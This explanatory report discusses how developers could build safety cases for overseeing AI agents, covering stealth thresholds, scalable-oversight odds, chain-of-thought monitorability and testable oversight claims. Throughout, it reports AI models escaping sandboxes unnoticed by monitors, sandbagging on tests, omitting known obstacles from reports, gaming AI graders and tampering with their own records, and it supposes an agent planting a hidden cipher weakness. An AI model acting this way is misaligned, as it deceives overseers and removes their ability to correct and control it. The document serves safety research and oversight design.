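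Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Better exploitation alone makes review less reliable, because a reviewer may let a small bug through on the assumption that nobody could do much with it. An agent skilled at exploiting small bugs could leave one in plain view and call it a mistake.

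HAWK was only a candidate, but on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that each company found mathematical weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the public faces no immediate threat. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is new and valid. Most people have to take this on trust, because even a result that is easy to check can be checked only by people who are allowed to see it.

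In all these cases a model found flaws in people's work, which is what an overseer would want. A bank would be foolish not to have a model test its new cipher by attacking it, if it could do so for $100,000. The test helps only if the attacking model is about as capable as the model that designed the cipher and doesn't share its goals.

### How well can experts and models judge?

Some of the most important decisions about AI safety depend on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced safety researchers read each group of proposals, independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly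 confident. Each model had to say which proposal in a pair the researchers preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77 per cent. Each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done no better than chance. In November, Wang reran the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. OpenAI had just judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so a model can evidently be very strong at work with checkable results without being good at this kind of judgement.

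The human figure is less impressive than it looks. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53 per cent before discussion. It rose to 68 per cent after discussion when the researchers felt strongly confident, and reached 77 per cent only for pairs with a wide gap in scores. Researchers would presumably agree less about proposals that are close in quality, where a subtle flaw would be hardest to spot. They were also judging short written plans. One reader, commenting on the forum version of *TASTE*, doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

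Fable 5 may do worse when two proposals answer the same research question. It got 69 per cent right on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each answers it. They think future models could close the gap with humans.

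For an overseer, approving a bad plan is usually worse than rejecting a good one. *SoundnessBench* (2026) measures the two errors separately by comparing models' verdicts on research proposals with expert opinions of their soundness. With standard instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. With stricter instructions, it rejected 55.6 per cent of the unsound proposals, but also about a quarter of the sound ones.

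Agents can make their work harder to understand without planning to deceive anyone. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An expert who relies on such a report won't learn about those obstacles. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

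Some evidence on whether models exploit such gaps is reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no instances. However, the models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models. Examiners can also confirm only the sabotage they recognise.

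### Can anyone measure ability beyond human level?

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that in many fields, testing whether a model is superhuman before letting it work there would fail, because humans grade the test. For example, grandmasters could have graded the moves of chess programs from 1970 onwards, and for decades their grades would have been a good guide to which program was best. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters prefer aren't always the ones that win. People know how good chess programs have become only because the programs can play each other.

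Most fields have no contest that would show whether a model is right when experts disagree with it. Manheim gives the example of a model that sees cancer on a scan where no doctor can. A test scored against doctors' readings counts the model's answer as an error. A diagnosis a year later could prove the model right, but somebody would have to go back and check. If the model instead recommends an unusual treatment and doctors reject it, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

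TASTE has this limitation. Suppose the researchers prefer the better proposal in 80 per cent of the pairs. A perfect judge would then score 80 per cent, while a model that copied the researchers' preferences could score nearly 100. In principle, a model with a poor score could have better judgement than the researchers. There is no evidence that this is true of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test couldn't detect it.

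Overseers can largely avoid this problem when the work can be checked. Nobody had to grade the attack on HAWK to show that a model had found something two years of review had missed. Manheim allows for this, expecting people to notice when a model rigorously proves things that humans cannot. Sometimes people can even measure how far ahead a model is. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player has to work out unfamiliar rules, and efficiency is measured by the number of moves. R&D World reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level than the human baseline in a run with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the organisation had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between humans and AI.

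A test with a maximum score gives much less information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking, and describes these as the limit of what the tests can measure. Two models that both score 100 per cent could differ enormously in ability. Open problems have no maximum score, but solving one also shows only that a model is at least capable enough to solve it.

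So Manheim's argument is weak for mathematics and attacks on ciphers, but strong for work that only experts can judge. That is also the work in which an agent could most easily do harm that overseers see but don't recognize. A developer may get no warning when a model becomes superhuman at writing plans that sound safe, even if the developer can tell when it becomes superhuman at breaking ciphers.

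One way around this problem is to measure how well overseers find flaws. Testers could have a model put a flaw into a piece of work, then ask experts or other models to find it. Because the testers know where the flaw is, they can count how often it is found without judging the work themselves. A model that deliberately chose easy flaws would make the overseers look better than they are.

### The odds when the agent is more capable

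Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran tests of this kind with pairs of AI models. One model tried to get past oversight and the other tried to stop it. Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. If *A* is the agent's rating and *O* is the overseer's, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

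If the overseer and the agent have equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins about 24 per cent of the time if the agent is 200 points ahead, 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent, at 400 points, and about 1 per cent at 800 points.

These ratings measure skill at a particular oversight game, not general ability. Engels and colleagues expected the two to be related in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line as its general ability increases, until it plays as well as anyone can and further ability doesn't help. The slope of the line strongly affects who wins. If the agent is 400 points ahead in general ability, but each general point adds only half a point in the game, it leads by 200 points in the game. If the rules favour the overseer by 300 points, the overseer ends up 100 points ahead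 and wins about 64 per cent of the time.

Proof checking is an extreme case of rules that favour the overseer. Once the overseer can run the proof checker Lean, a more capable opponent has no better chance of getting a false proof accepted, provided that Lean is sound.

Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games. As a rough measure of general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against an agent rated 400 points above its overseer.

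| Game | What happens | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses | 51.7% |
| Mafia | One player hides among five villagers, who vote on whom to remove | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a fault in a program and a reviewer looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A model role-plays an escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

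The result for debate is in practice no better than the others, because a judge could be right half the time by guessing. Engels and colleagues estimated all four figures from lines they fitted to the results, rather than by counting games won.

The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed. If the game favours neither side, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success, because each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time and both succeed only about 6 per cent of the time. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one step succeeds half the time and two steps succeed about 58 per cent of the time. Extra steps therefore help most where oversight already has an advantage. Developers would also need to repeat the process for later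 models. If each round had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one failure were permanent, their chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven rounds.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the games to the bank's problem, and its detailed results are more encouraging than the 10 per cent estimate. Even the strongest attackers won not much more than 50 per cent of the time against the weakest reviewers. More capable attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers. In the other three games, the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than the opponent's did.

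But the backdoors were simple and, according to Engels and colleagues, often obvious to humans, whereas real ones can be spread across many files. The study also used models available in early 2025, which were following instructions to deceive and knew no mathematics that human experts did not. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a cryptographer would do against a 2026 model, though the formula still shows how quickly the odds can worsen when a task favours the more capable side. Unlike a chess player, an overseer may also not know when they have lost.

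### When models stop writing out their reasoning

Overseers who can't understand an agent's work may still be able to understand the intention behind it. The bank's experts can't see the weakness in their new cipher, but if the agent wrote in its reasoning that it chose the design because it knew how to break the cipher, anyone could see the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their deception this openly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

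Overseers most need to read an agent's reasoning when its actions look innocent, but this check may be least dependable in those cases. According to research that Brodsky describes in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026), AI safety monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in December 2026, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only those that would take such a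 student up to about 6 minutes.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models that were told to do this, and AISI had no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes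 that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that watching actions is still useful against elaborate plans.

The monitor in that test could look for the actions involved in an escape. But an agent that designs a weak cipher takes only the actions its task calls for, so even a perfect record of them might contain nothing suspicious.

The loss of written reasoning seems to be partly a side effect of making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI calls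 its two measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, GPT-6 Astra already writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend.

Experts disagree about how far this will go. For a report in May 2026, UK AISI interviewed 25 people from AI developers, government, universities and other organisations, and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the interviewees disagreed about whether future models will do all their reasoning in internal states that people can't read, and about whether monitoring and restricting a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers track these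 changes, design models so that people can still oversee them, and invest in other oversight methods before the present ones fail.

For now, an agent that wanted to plant a subtle weakness in a cipher would probably have to write out a lot of reasoning. A problem that takes a strong student 40 minutes is much easier than finding a weakness that expert reviewers missed for two years, and Mythos Preview needed 60 hours to find such a weakness in HAWK. Keeping revealing remarks out of that much reasoning is still difficult. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the monitoring of their work, but 凤凰网科技 reports that their reasoning was still transparent at the time. An overseer who reads such reasoning can tell that something is wrong without understanding the cipher.

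## How could a safety case lower its threshold?

Barrett and colleagues recommended that the developer either lower its stealth threshold or make a stronger claim about oversight. A lower threshold makes the claim about oversight easier to defend, because ordinary checks are more likely to stop everyone of average skill than to stop everyone except the very best. But the developer must then show that its model is less stealthy than an average person, which will be true of fewer models.

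A developer could choose a lower percentile of human skill, test agents under the conditions they will work in, set a separate threshold for each deployment, or add an early-warning level below the danger level. It could also combine these options.

### A lower percentile of human skill

The simplest change is to replace "the most skilled humans" with a lower standard, such as the average employee. The pass mark in Google DeepMind's 2025 stealth tests was already close to that standard, and the gap between it and the official threshold was a safety margin. If the pass mark became the threshold, the margin would disappear, and the developer would need a lower pass mark to restore it.

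A lower percentile is easier to measure. A group of 20 randomly chosen testers has only an 18 per cent chance of including anyone from the top 1 per cent, and a developer would need 299 testers to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Estimating average skill takes far fewer testers. The most skilled saboteurs are also unlikely to volunteer.

Percentiles rank people but don't show how often anyone succeeds. Suppose that even the clumsiest employee could get sabotage past the checks once in 1,000 attempts, perhaps because a reviewer was ill that day. An agent with the same success rate would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, if nobody stopped it after a failure. The developer can't set a percentile threshold below the clumsiest employee, so for an agent with enough attempts, it has to express the threshold as a success rate instead.

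### Testing agents under working conditions

Developers could still compare the agent with humans, but under more realistic conditions. Testers would give the agent the speed, tools, memory and number of attempts that it will have in use, and compare it with employees who have normal hours and access. The same overseers would check both while handling their usual workload. The testers would measure how much harm each did before someone intervened.

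A comparison between an agent and an employee can reverse depending on whether success is measured per attempt or per month. Suppose an employee succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts and has two chances a month, while an agent succeeds on 0.1 per cent and has 100 chances. The agent is a tenth as likely to succeed on each attempt, but over a month it has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 2 per cent for the employee.

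A test like this takes account of speed and review capacity, so nobody has to guess how many percentiles a tenfold speed advantage is worth. But it is expensive, and overseers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual. The testers also have to simulate the harm, and somebody has to be able to recognise it.

Google partly does this in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks. It says it tries to give models suitable supporting software, computing power and other aids, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with them. It makes no similar commitment to match the number of attempts. Testers also need the safety case to describe the deployment before they can reproduce it, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the 2025 safety case covered only the language model or also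 its memory, tools and safeguards.

### How far the threshold must fall

Let *R* be the total risk that the developer will accept and *n* the number of independent attempts that the agent will have. If nothing stops the agent between attempts, its success rate per attempt, *s*, must satisfy

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ ≤ *R*

When *R* is small, this means *s* can be at most about *R*/*n*. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the agent's chance of success on each attempt must be no more than about 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. A developer that would accept a 1 per cent success rate for a single attempt therefore has to lower its threshold by a factor of 1,000.

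The developer then has to show that the model's success rate is below this level. If the true rate is *s*, the chance of seeing no successes in *N* trials is (1 − *s*)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *N* ≈ 3/*s*, so after *N* trials without a success, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 per cent takes about 300,000 trials without a success.

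Putting the two results together gives

trials needed ≈ 3*n* / *R*

With *R* at 1 per cent, the developer needs 300 clean trials for every attempt that the agent will have in use.

If each trial takes an hour and needs no people, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish the work in under two weeks. But ten full-time human reviewers, spending 24 minutes on each check, would need about six years. The developer would almost certainly use AI reviewers, and the result would then apply only to oversight by those reviewers.

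After a single success, the developer would also need about 474,000 trials in total to reach the same confidence. Even a model with a true success rate of one in a million, ten times lower than required, would have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300,000 trials.

There are ways to reduce the number of trials, but each adds an assumption:

- **Test the steps separately.** Suppose a scheme has five steps and the agent gets through each at most 10 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole scheme succeeds at most 0.001 per cent of the time. The developer could show this with 95 per cent confidence from 44 failures at each step, or 220 trials in all. But an agent that can fool one reviewer can probably fool the next, and some harms take only one step.
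- **Extrapolate from the worst cases.** The method of Jones and colleagues for forecasting rare behaviour needs far fewer trials, but its forecasts for power-seeking answers were typically wrong by a factor of 11. To allow for an error of that size, the forecast would have to be below about 0.00009 per cent.
- **Count on catching the agent.** If overseers catch the agent on 5 per cent of its attempts and always stop it for good, it can have a success rate of about 0.05 per cent without the total risk exceeding 1 per cent. About 6,000 clean trials would then be enough. This assumes that overseers recognise sabotage when they catch it, which Société Générale's control staff did not.

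More trials can't fix the main weakness of black-box testing, which is that testers see what a model does but not why. The rule of three works only if the model tries as hard in the test as it would in a real attempt. A model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, could fail all 300,000 trials. If the developer thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance of this, 300,000 failures should leave the chance at 10 per cent or slightly higher, because a sandbagging model would produce the same result.

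Black-box tests also don't show why an honest model failed. It might have lacked a general ability to plan, or only one piece of information that a later user will include in its instructions. Both explanations fit the same failures, but they have very different implications for how long the safety case will last.

### Separate thresholds for separate deployments

An agent that tidies up experiment code needs a less demanding threshold than one that can change software on a billion phones. The Google DeepMind safety case covered "internal deployment", and Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this meant the AI laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search.

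They compared the case with ASIL, the car industry's scheme for deciding how rigorous safety work must be. It considers how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it, and how well someone could control the situation. An AI developer could ask the same questions about each deployment. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference, as these figures for a total risk of 1 per cent show.

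| Attempts in the deployment | Highest acceptable success rate per attempt | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001% | 30 million |

Separate thresholds for each deployment need a shared limit on total risk. If a company has 100 deployments and accepts a 1 per cent risk of severe harm from each, the chance of severe harm from at least one is 63 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, it could allow each deployment only about 0.01 per cent. Dividing up the work therefore doesn't reduce the testing needed if every deployment is equally dangerous. The company can reduce testing by finding deployments in which the agent has no route to severe harm and concentrating on the rest.

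Deployments also change. A team may start with an agent that can only read files, later let it edit them, and then start releasing its edits automatically. The old threshold can then become too high even if nobody retrains the model. The safety case would have to specify which new tools or permissions invalidate it, and somebody would have to check for them.

### An early-warning level

An early-warning level gives the developer time to prepare before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous, which stays the same. The gap between the two levels must be larger if models improve faster or the developer tests them less often. Suppose an agent's success rate triples every three months and the developer tests it every six months. The rate could rise ninefold between tests, so the warning level can be no higher than a ninth of the danger level. If the danger level is 0.001 per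 cent, confirming that a model is below the warning level would take about 2.7 million trials without a single success.

Developers use easier tasks as early warnings of dangerous capabilities. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. The company also runs extra tests when it detects a significant jump in ability.

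This assumption fails if abilities improve in sudden jumps that the company doesn't notice. Scores on tests that need a long chain of correct steps are especially prone to such jumps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80 per cent of the time will complete the chain about 1 per cent of the time, but at 98 per cent per step it will complete it about 67 per cent of the time.

### Google's tracked capability level

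Version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026, introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness. According to Google, a model reaches it when its instrumental reasoning (its ability to work out the steps towards a goal) gives it enough of two abilities:

- situational awareness, or the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting"
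- stealth, or the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms"

"Enough" means that, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

This is a lower bar than top human-level stealth. It refers to basic oversight and doesn't mention human skill. The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, so on a strict reading, the level would count as reached if Google's tests were too weak to settle the question. But the definition gives no success rate, number of attempts or list of oversight mechanisms, so outsiders can't easily check whether Google has applied it correctly.

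When a model reaches the level, Google says it will periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after its safeguards. The assessment must cover high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It can accept the risk if the safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have inclinations that would lead to significant harm. Google must find the risk acceptable for external releases and high-risk internal uses, but not for further development of the model. For all three, it must also judge that the model's weights are secure enough, or that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

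Google still relies on an inability argument for models that reach none of its levels. It accepts the risk from these models because they shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google has to argue from safeguards or the model's inclinations instead, but it doesn't have to write a safety case, which the framework requires only for critical levels.

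Google had already used almost the same definition in version 3.0, from September 2025, for "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1". That was a critical level, but Google called its whole approach to misalignment exploratory and illustrative. It set no rules for accepting the risk and said only that it might monitor the model's chain of thought in high-stakes internal uses. In version 3.1, Google gave the definition a lower severity but attached definite consequences to it.

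Version 3.0 also had an Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, for models that might be stealthy enough to evade monitoring of their written output, including their reasoning. Google was still researching how to respond to such models. Version 3.1 has no equivalent. Its two critical levels above the tracked level concern how much a model can speed up or automate AI research. Google says that misalignment risks may become severe at those levels, but a model could become much stealthier without reaching either.

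Version 3.1 doesn't give agents' speed or number of opportunities as a reason for the tracked level. Google says the level is meant to capture significant risks that may arise at lower levels of ability. The nearest thing to opportunity in version 3.1 is a factor it lists for assessing the remaining risk: small, private deployments may be much less risky than large or public ones. That factor can affect what Google does after a model reaches the level, but not where the level is set. So the change isn't evidence that Google accepted the reviewers' argument for a lower threshold, even though it came in the same month as their review.

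### Results for Gemini models

In the May 2025 tests, no model solved six of the eleven situational-awareness challenges. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind reported that the model performed inconsistently on the other challenges and was similar in stealth to its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. It did not reach the alert threshold for misalignment or either level of instrumental reasoning. The tracked level has almost the same definition as the lower of those two, so Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably had not reached that either.

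The improvement came only three months after Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If a model can go from unreliable to nearly perfect on several challenges in a single release, a buffer that has to last until the next round of tests may need to be large. The argument that Gemini couldn't scheme effectively also came to depend more on its lack of stealth, where the results had changed little.

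These misalignment results are for Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. In hacking tests, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google DeepMind accounted for computing costs. Longer reasoning is therefore not always the strongest way to use a model, and a full test of stealth would try several modes at the same cost.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assessed a newer model against both the tracked and critical levels. The February result doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Argon has reached the tracked level, because the two models are a generation apart. The October report also assesses loss of control more broadly and lists monitoring and prevention among its safeguards, so Google DeepMind's case for the newer model draws on more than a lack of stealth.

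### Useful models soon pass a low threshold

Lowering the threshold shortens the time an inability argument remains useful. Suppose a model family's success rate at covert sabotage doubles every four months. If the threshold is lowered by a factor of 1,000, models need about ten fewer doublings to reach it, so they get there about 40 months earlier. Models that were less than 40 months from the old threshold have already passed the new one.

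Once a model passes the threshold, the inability argument no longer supports the safety case. The argument is only that models below the threshold can't cause severe harm, so a model above it may or may not be dangerous. Even if the model has only just passed, the developer can't use the argument again without evidence for a higher threshold. Otherwise, the developer has to restrict the model, show that oversight will stop it from causing severe harm, or show that it won't scheme. The last option means answering the question about the model's goals, which developers had hoped to avoid.

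Ordinary product development will push models past the threshold even if nobody wants a stealthy model. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes AI products more useful, as do some of the abilities behind stealth and deception. An assistant that knows the limits of its own memory can plan a long job better, and one that negotiates for its user has to avoid revealing the highest price the user would pay. A developer is working to add many of the abilities that its safety case depends on the model not having. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what behaviour would show that it was no longer valid.

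A low threshold can still be useful. If a model crosses it well before becoming dangerous, the developer has time to build other safeguards and test them on a model that probably can't defeat them. The benefit depends on the developer treating the result as a deadline for building those safeguards. The developer could instead raise the threshold again, and would face commercial pressure to do so whenever a valuable model crossed it.

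### Harm that needs no stealth

Lowering a stealth threshold removes only the risks that depend on stealth. Suppose an agent has ten possible ways to cause severe harm. Four need top human-level stealth, three need average stealth, and three need none. A model just below a top human-level threshold could use six of them. If the developer lowers the threshold to average stealth, a model just below it could use only the three that need no stealth. Lowering the threshold further won't remove those three, because even a model with no stealth can use them.

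Such routes include a single faulty update like CrowdStrike's, a cipher with a weakness known only to its designer, and harm that a fast agent can finish before anyone intervenes. Barrett and colleagues add that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without misalignment, and that people who rely too much on AI could gradually weaken a company's safeguards. Measuring stealth would not reveal those problems.

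Developers need other kinds of threshold for these routes, such as limits on what an agent can change without approval or on what kinds of work it can do. Google's critical levels for AI research are an example of the latter, since a model could reach them without hiding anything. They are also far above human-level performance on individual tasks. On one research task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds of the human reference solution. According to Google DeepMind, its average score across all the research tasks was also above the human reference score, but the model remained below the alert threshold. Matching people on separate tasks is much easier than speeding up a whole field of research, but an agent may be able to cause a severe accident through just one task.

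## What would a stronger claim about oversight have to show?

Instead of lowering its stealth threshold, a developer can make a stronger claim about oversight. The developer would have to show that its agents face checks strong enough to make up for their speed, numbers and unusual abilities. That may be achievable, because agents are in some ways much easier to oversee than people.

### Ways agents are easier to oversee than staff

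A developer can log every command an agent runs, every file it opens and every message it sends, along with any reasoning it writes out, whereas no employer can record everything an employee does, let alone thinks. Investigators can search the agent's logs after an incident instead of relying on what people remember.

Developers can also run thousands of tests on an agent. They can give each test to a fresh copy that remembers none of the others, and change one detail at a time to find out what affects its behaviour. A bank can't stage 10,000 opportunities for fraud to test a trader, who would soon realise they were being tested.

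Pausing an agent also does little harm. A company that suspends an employee on a weak suspicion may lose a good employee or end up in court. If it pauses an agent for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong, it loses ten minutes of work. If it does find something wrong, the developer can retrain the model or withdraw every copy.

These advantages help only if the developer uses them. OpenAI, for example, had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning but wasn't running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Retraining can also backfire, because a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide the behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it. Anthropic ran into a related problem by accident. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, quotes its estimate that the grading process was exposed to Claude Mythos Preview's written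 reasoning in 5.1 per cent of training episodes. Anthropic believes this made the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

### Seven things to prove

The three objections to the human-level threshold were that agents act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm, and may have superhuman abilities. To answer all three, a developer would need evidence on at least seven points.

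| Point to prove | Question | Objection it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the agent's actions does a check examine? | More opportunities |
| Detection rate | What share of the harmful actions it examines does the check flag? | More opportunities |
| Response delay | Can someone stop the agent before the harm becomes severe? | Speed |
| Review capacity | Can overseers properly examine everything that reaches them? | More opportunities |
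| Independence | Do different checks miss different things? | More opportunities |
| Understanding | Would overseers recognise harm in the work they examine? | Superhuman ability |
| Authority | Can the person who sees the problem stop the agent? | Speed |

Strength on one point doesn't make up for weakness on another. For a check to stop a harmful action, it has to examine the action and flag it, and then someone has to review the alert properly and act in time. If each of these four stages works 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of stopping the action is

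0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A second, equally good chain of checks would raise this figure from 66 per cent to about 88 per cent if it failed independently of the first. If both chains failed on the same actions, the figure would not change.

### Which system does the claim cover?

To supply this evidence, a developer must describe how it deploys the agent. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had described default oversight only in the abstract, without specifying who reviews the agent's work, who can approve its actions, how fast anyone can intervene, where alerts go, or how to shut the agent down.

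The reviewers therefore built their own model of the deployed system. It has eleven components in four layers:

- Human governance: the people who set the task, and the people who review the work or intervene.
- Orchestration: the software that runs the agent step by step, the part that assembles its instructions and context, and its memory.
- Inference: the language model itself.
- Control and execution: the access rules, the gateway to the agent's tools, the safety monitors, the logs, and the procedure for escalating alerts and handling incidents.

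Google DeepMind tested only the language model, which is one of the eleven. Most of the evidence for an oversight claim has to come from the other ten. Coverage, for instance, depends on whether every action goes through the tool gateway, and response delay depends on the escalation procedure. The reviewers also distinguish between setting the task, reviewing the work, and being able to block actions or take the system offline. If a company gives all three roles to one engineer, it is relying on that engineer to halt their own project.

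Barrett and colleagues want the safety case to lapse if the oversight it names is missing. They also want the developer to state what would trigger a fresh assessment, such as a new model version or wider access. Google DeepMind had extended its conclusion to immediate successors within four months, without tying it to anything measurable.

A lapse condition works only if someone notices that the oversight is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time. A harmless test message that the filters should block, sent through those platforms every day, would have exposed the gap on the first day.

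### From "overseen like an employee" to a testable claim

Suppose a payments company writes in its safety case for a coding agent that "the agent is overseen like an employee". It is unclear which kind of employee this means, since an intern and a systems administrator face very different checks. An employee's access usually follows from their role, but one agent may do work that belongs to several roles. Google DeepMind's head of security made this point in Kahn's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026), adding that it can be unclear who in the organisation an agent is working for.

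The company could replace the sentence with a claim like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

Up to 20 copies of one named model version may submit a total of 200 changes a day to the payment software, under the following conditions.

- Coverage: an automatic monitor examines at least 99 per cent of the agents' actions.
- Detection rate: the monitor flags at least 90 per cent of sabotage that security staff plant to test it.
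- Independence: a second check, built on another developer's model, flags at least half of the planted sabotage that the monitor misses.
- Response delay: staff pause a copy within 10 minutes of an alert, at any hour, and transfer limits keep the money it could lose in that time below $100,000.
- Review capacity: three reviewers receive at most 60 alerts a day between them and spend 20 minutes on each.
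- Understanding: reviewers find at least 80 per cent of the flaws that testers plant in finished work, and the company doesn't release changes that they can't explain.
- Authority: any reviewer can stop all 20 copies without asking a manager, and the team practises this every month.

The claim lapses if the company changes the model, its tools or its permissions, or fails to meet any one of the conditions for more than a day.

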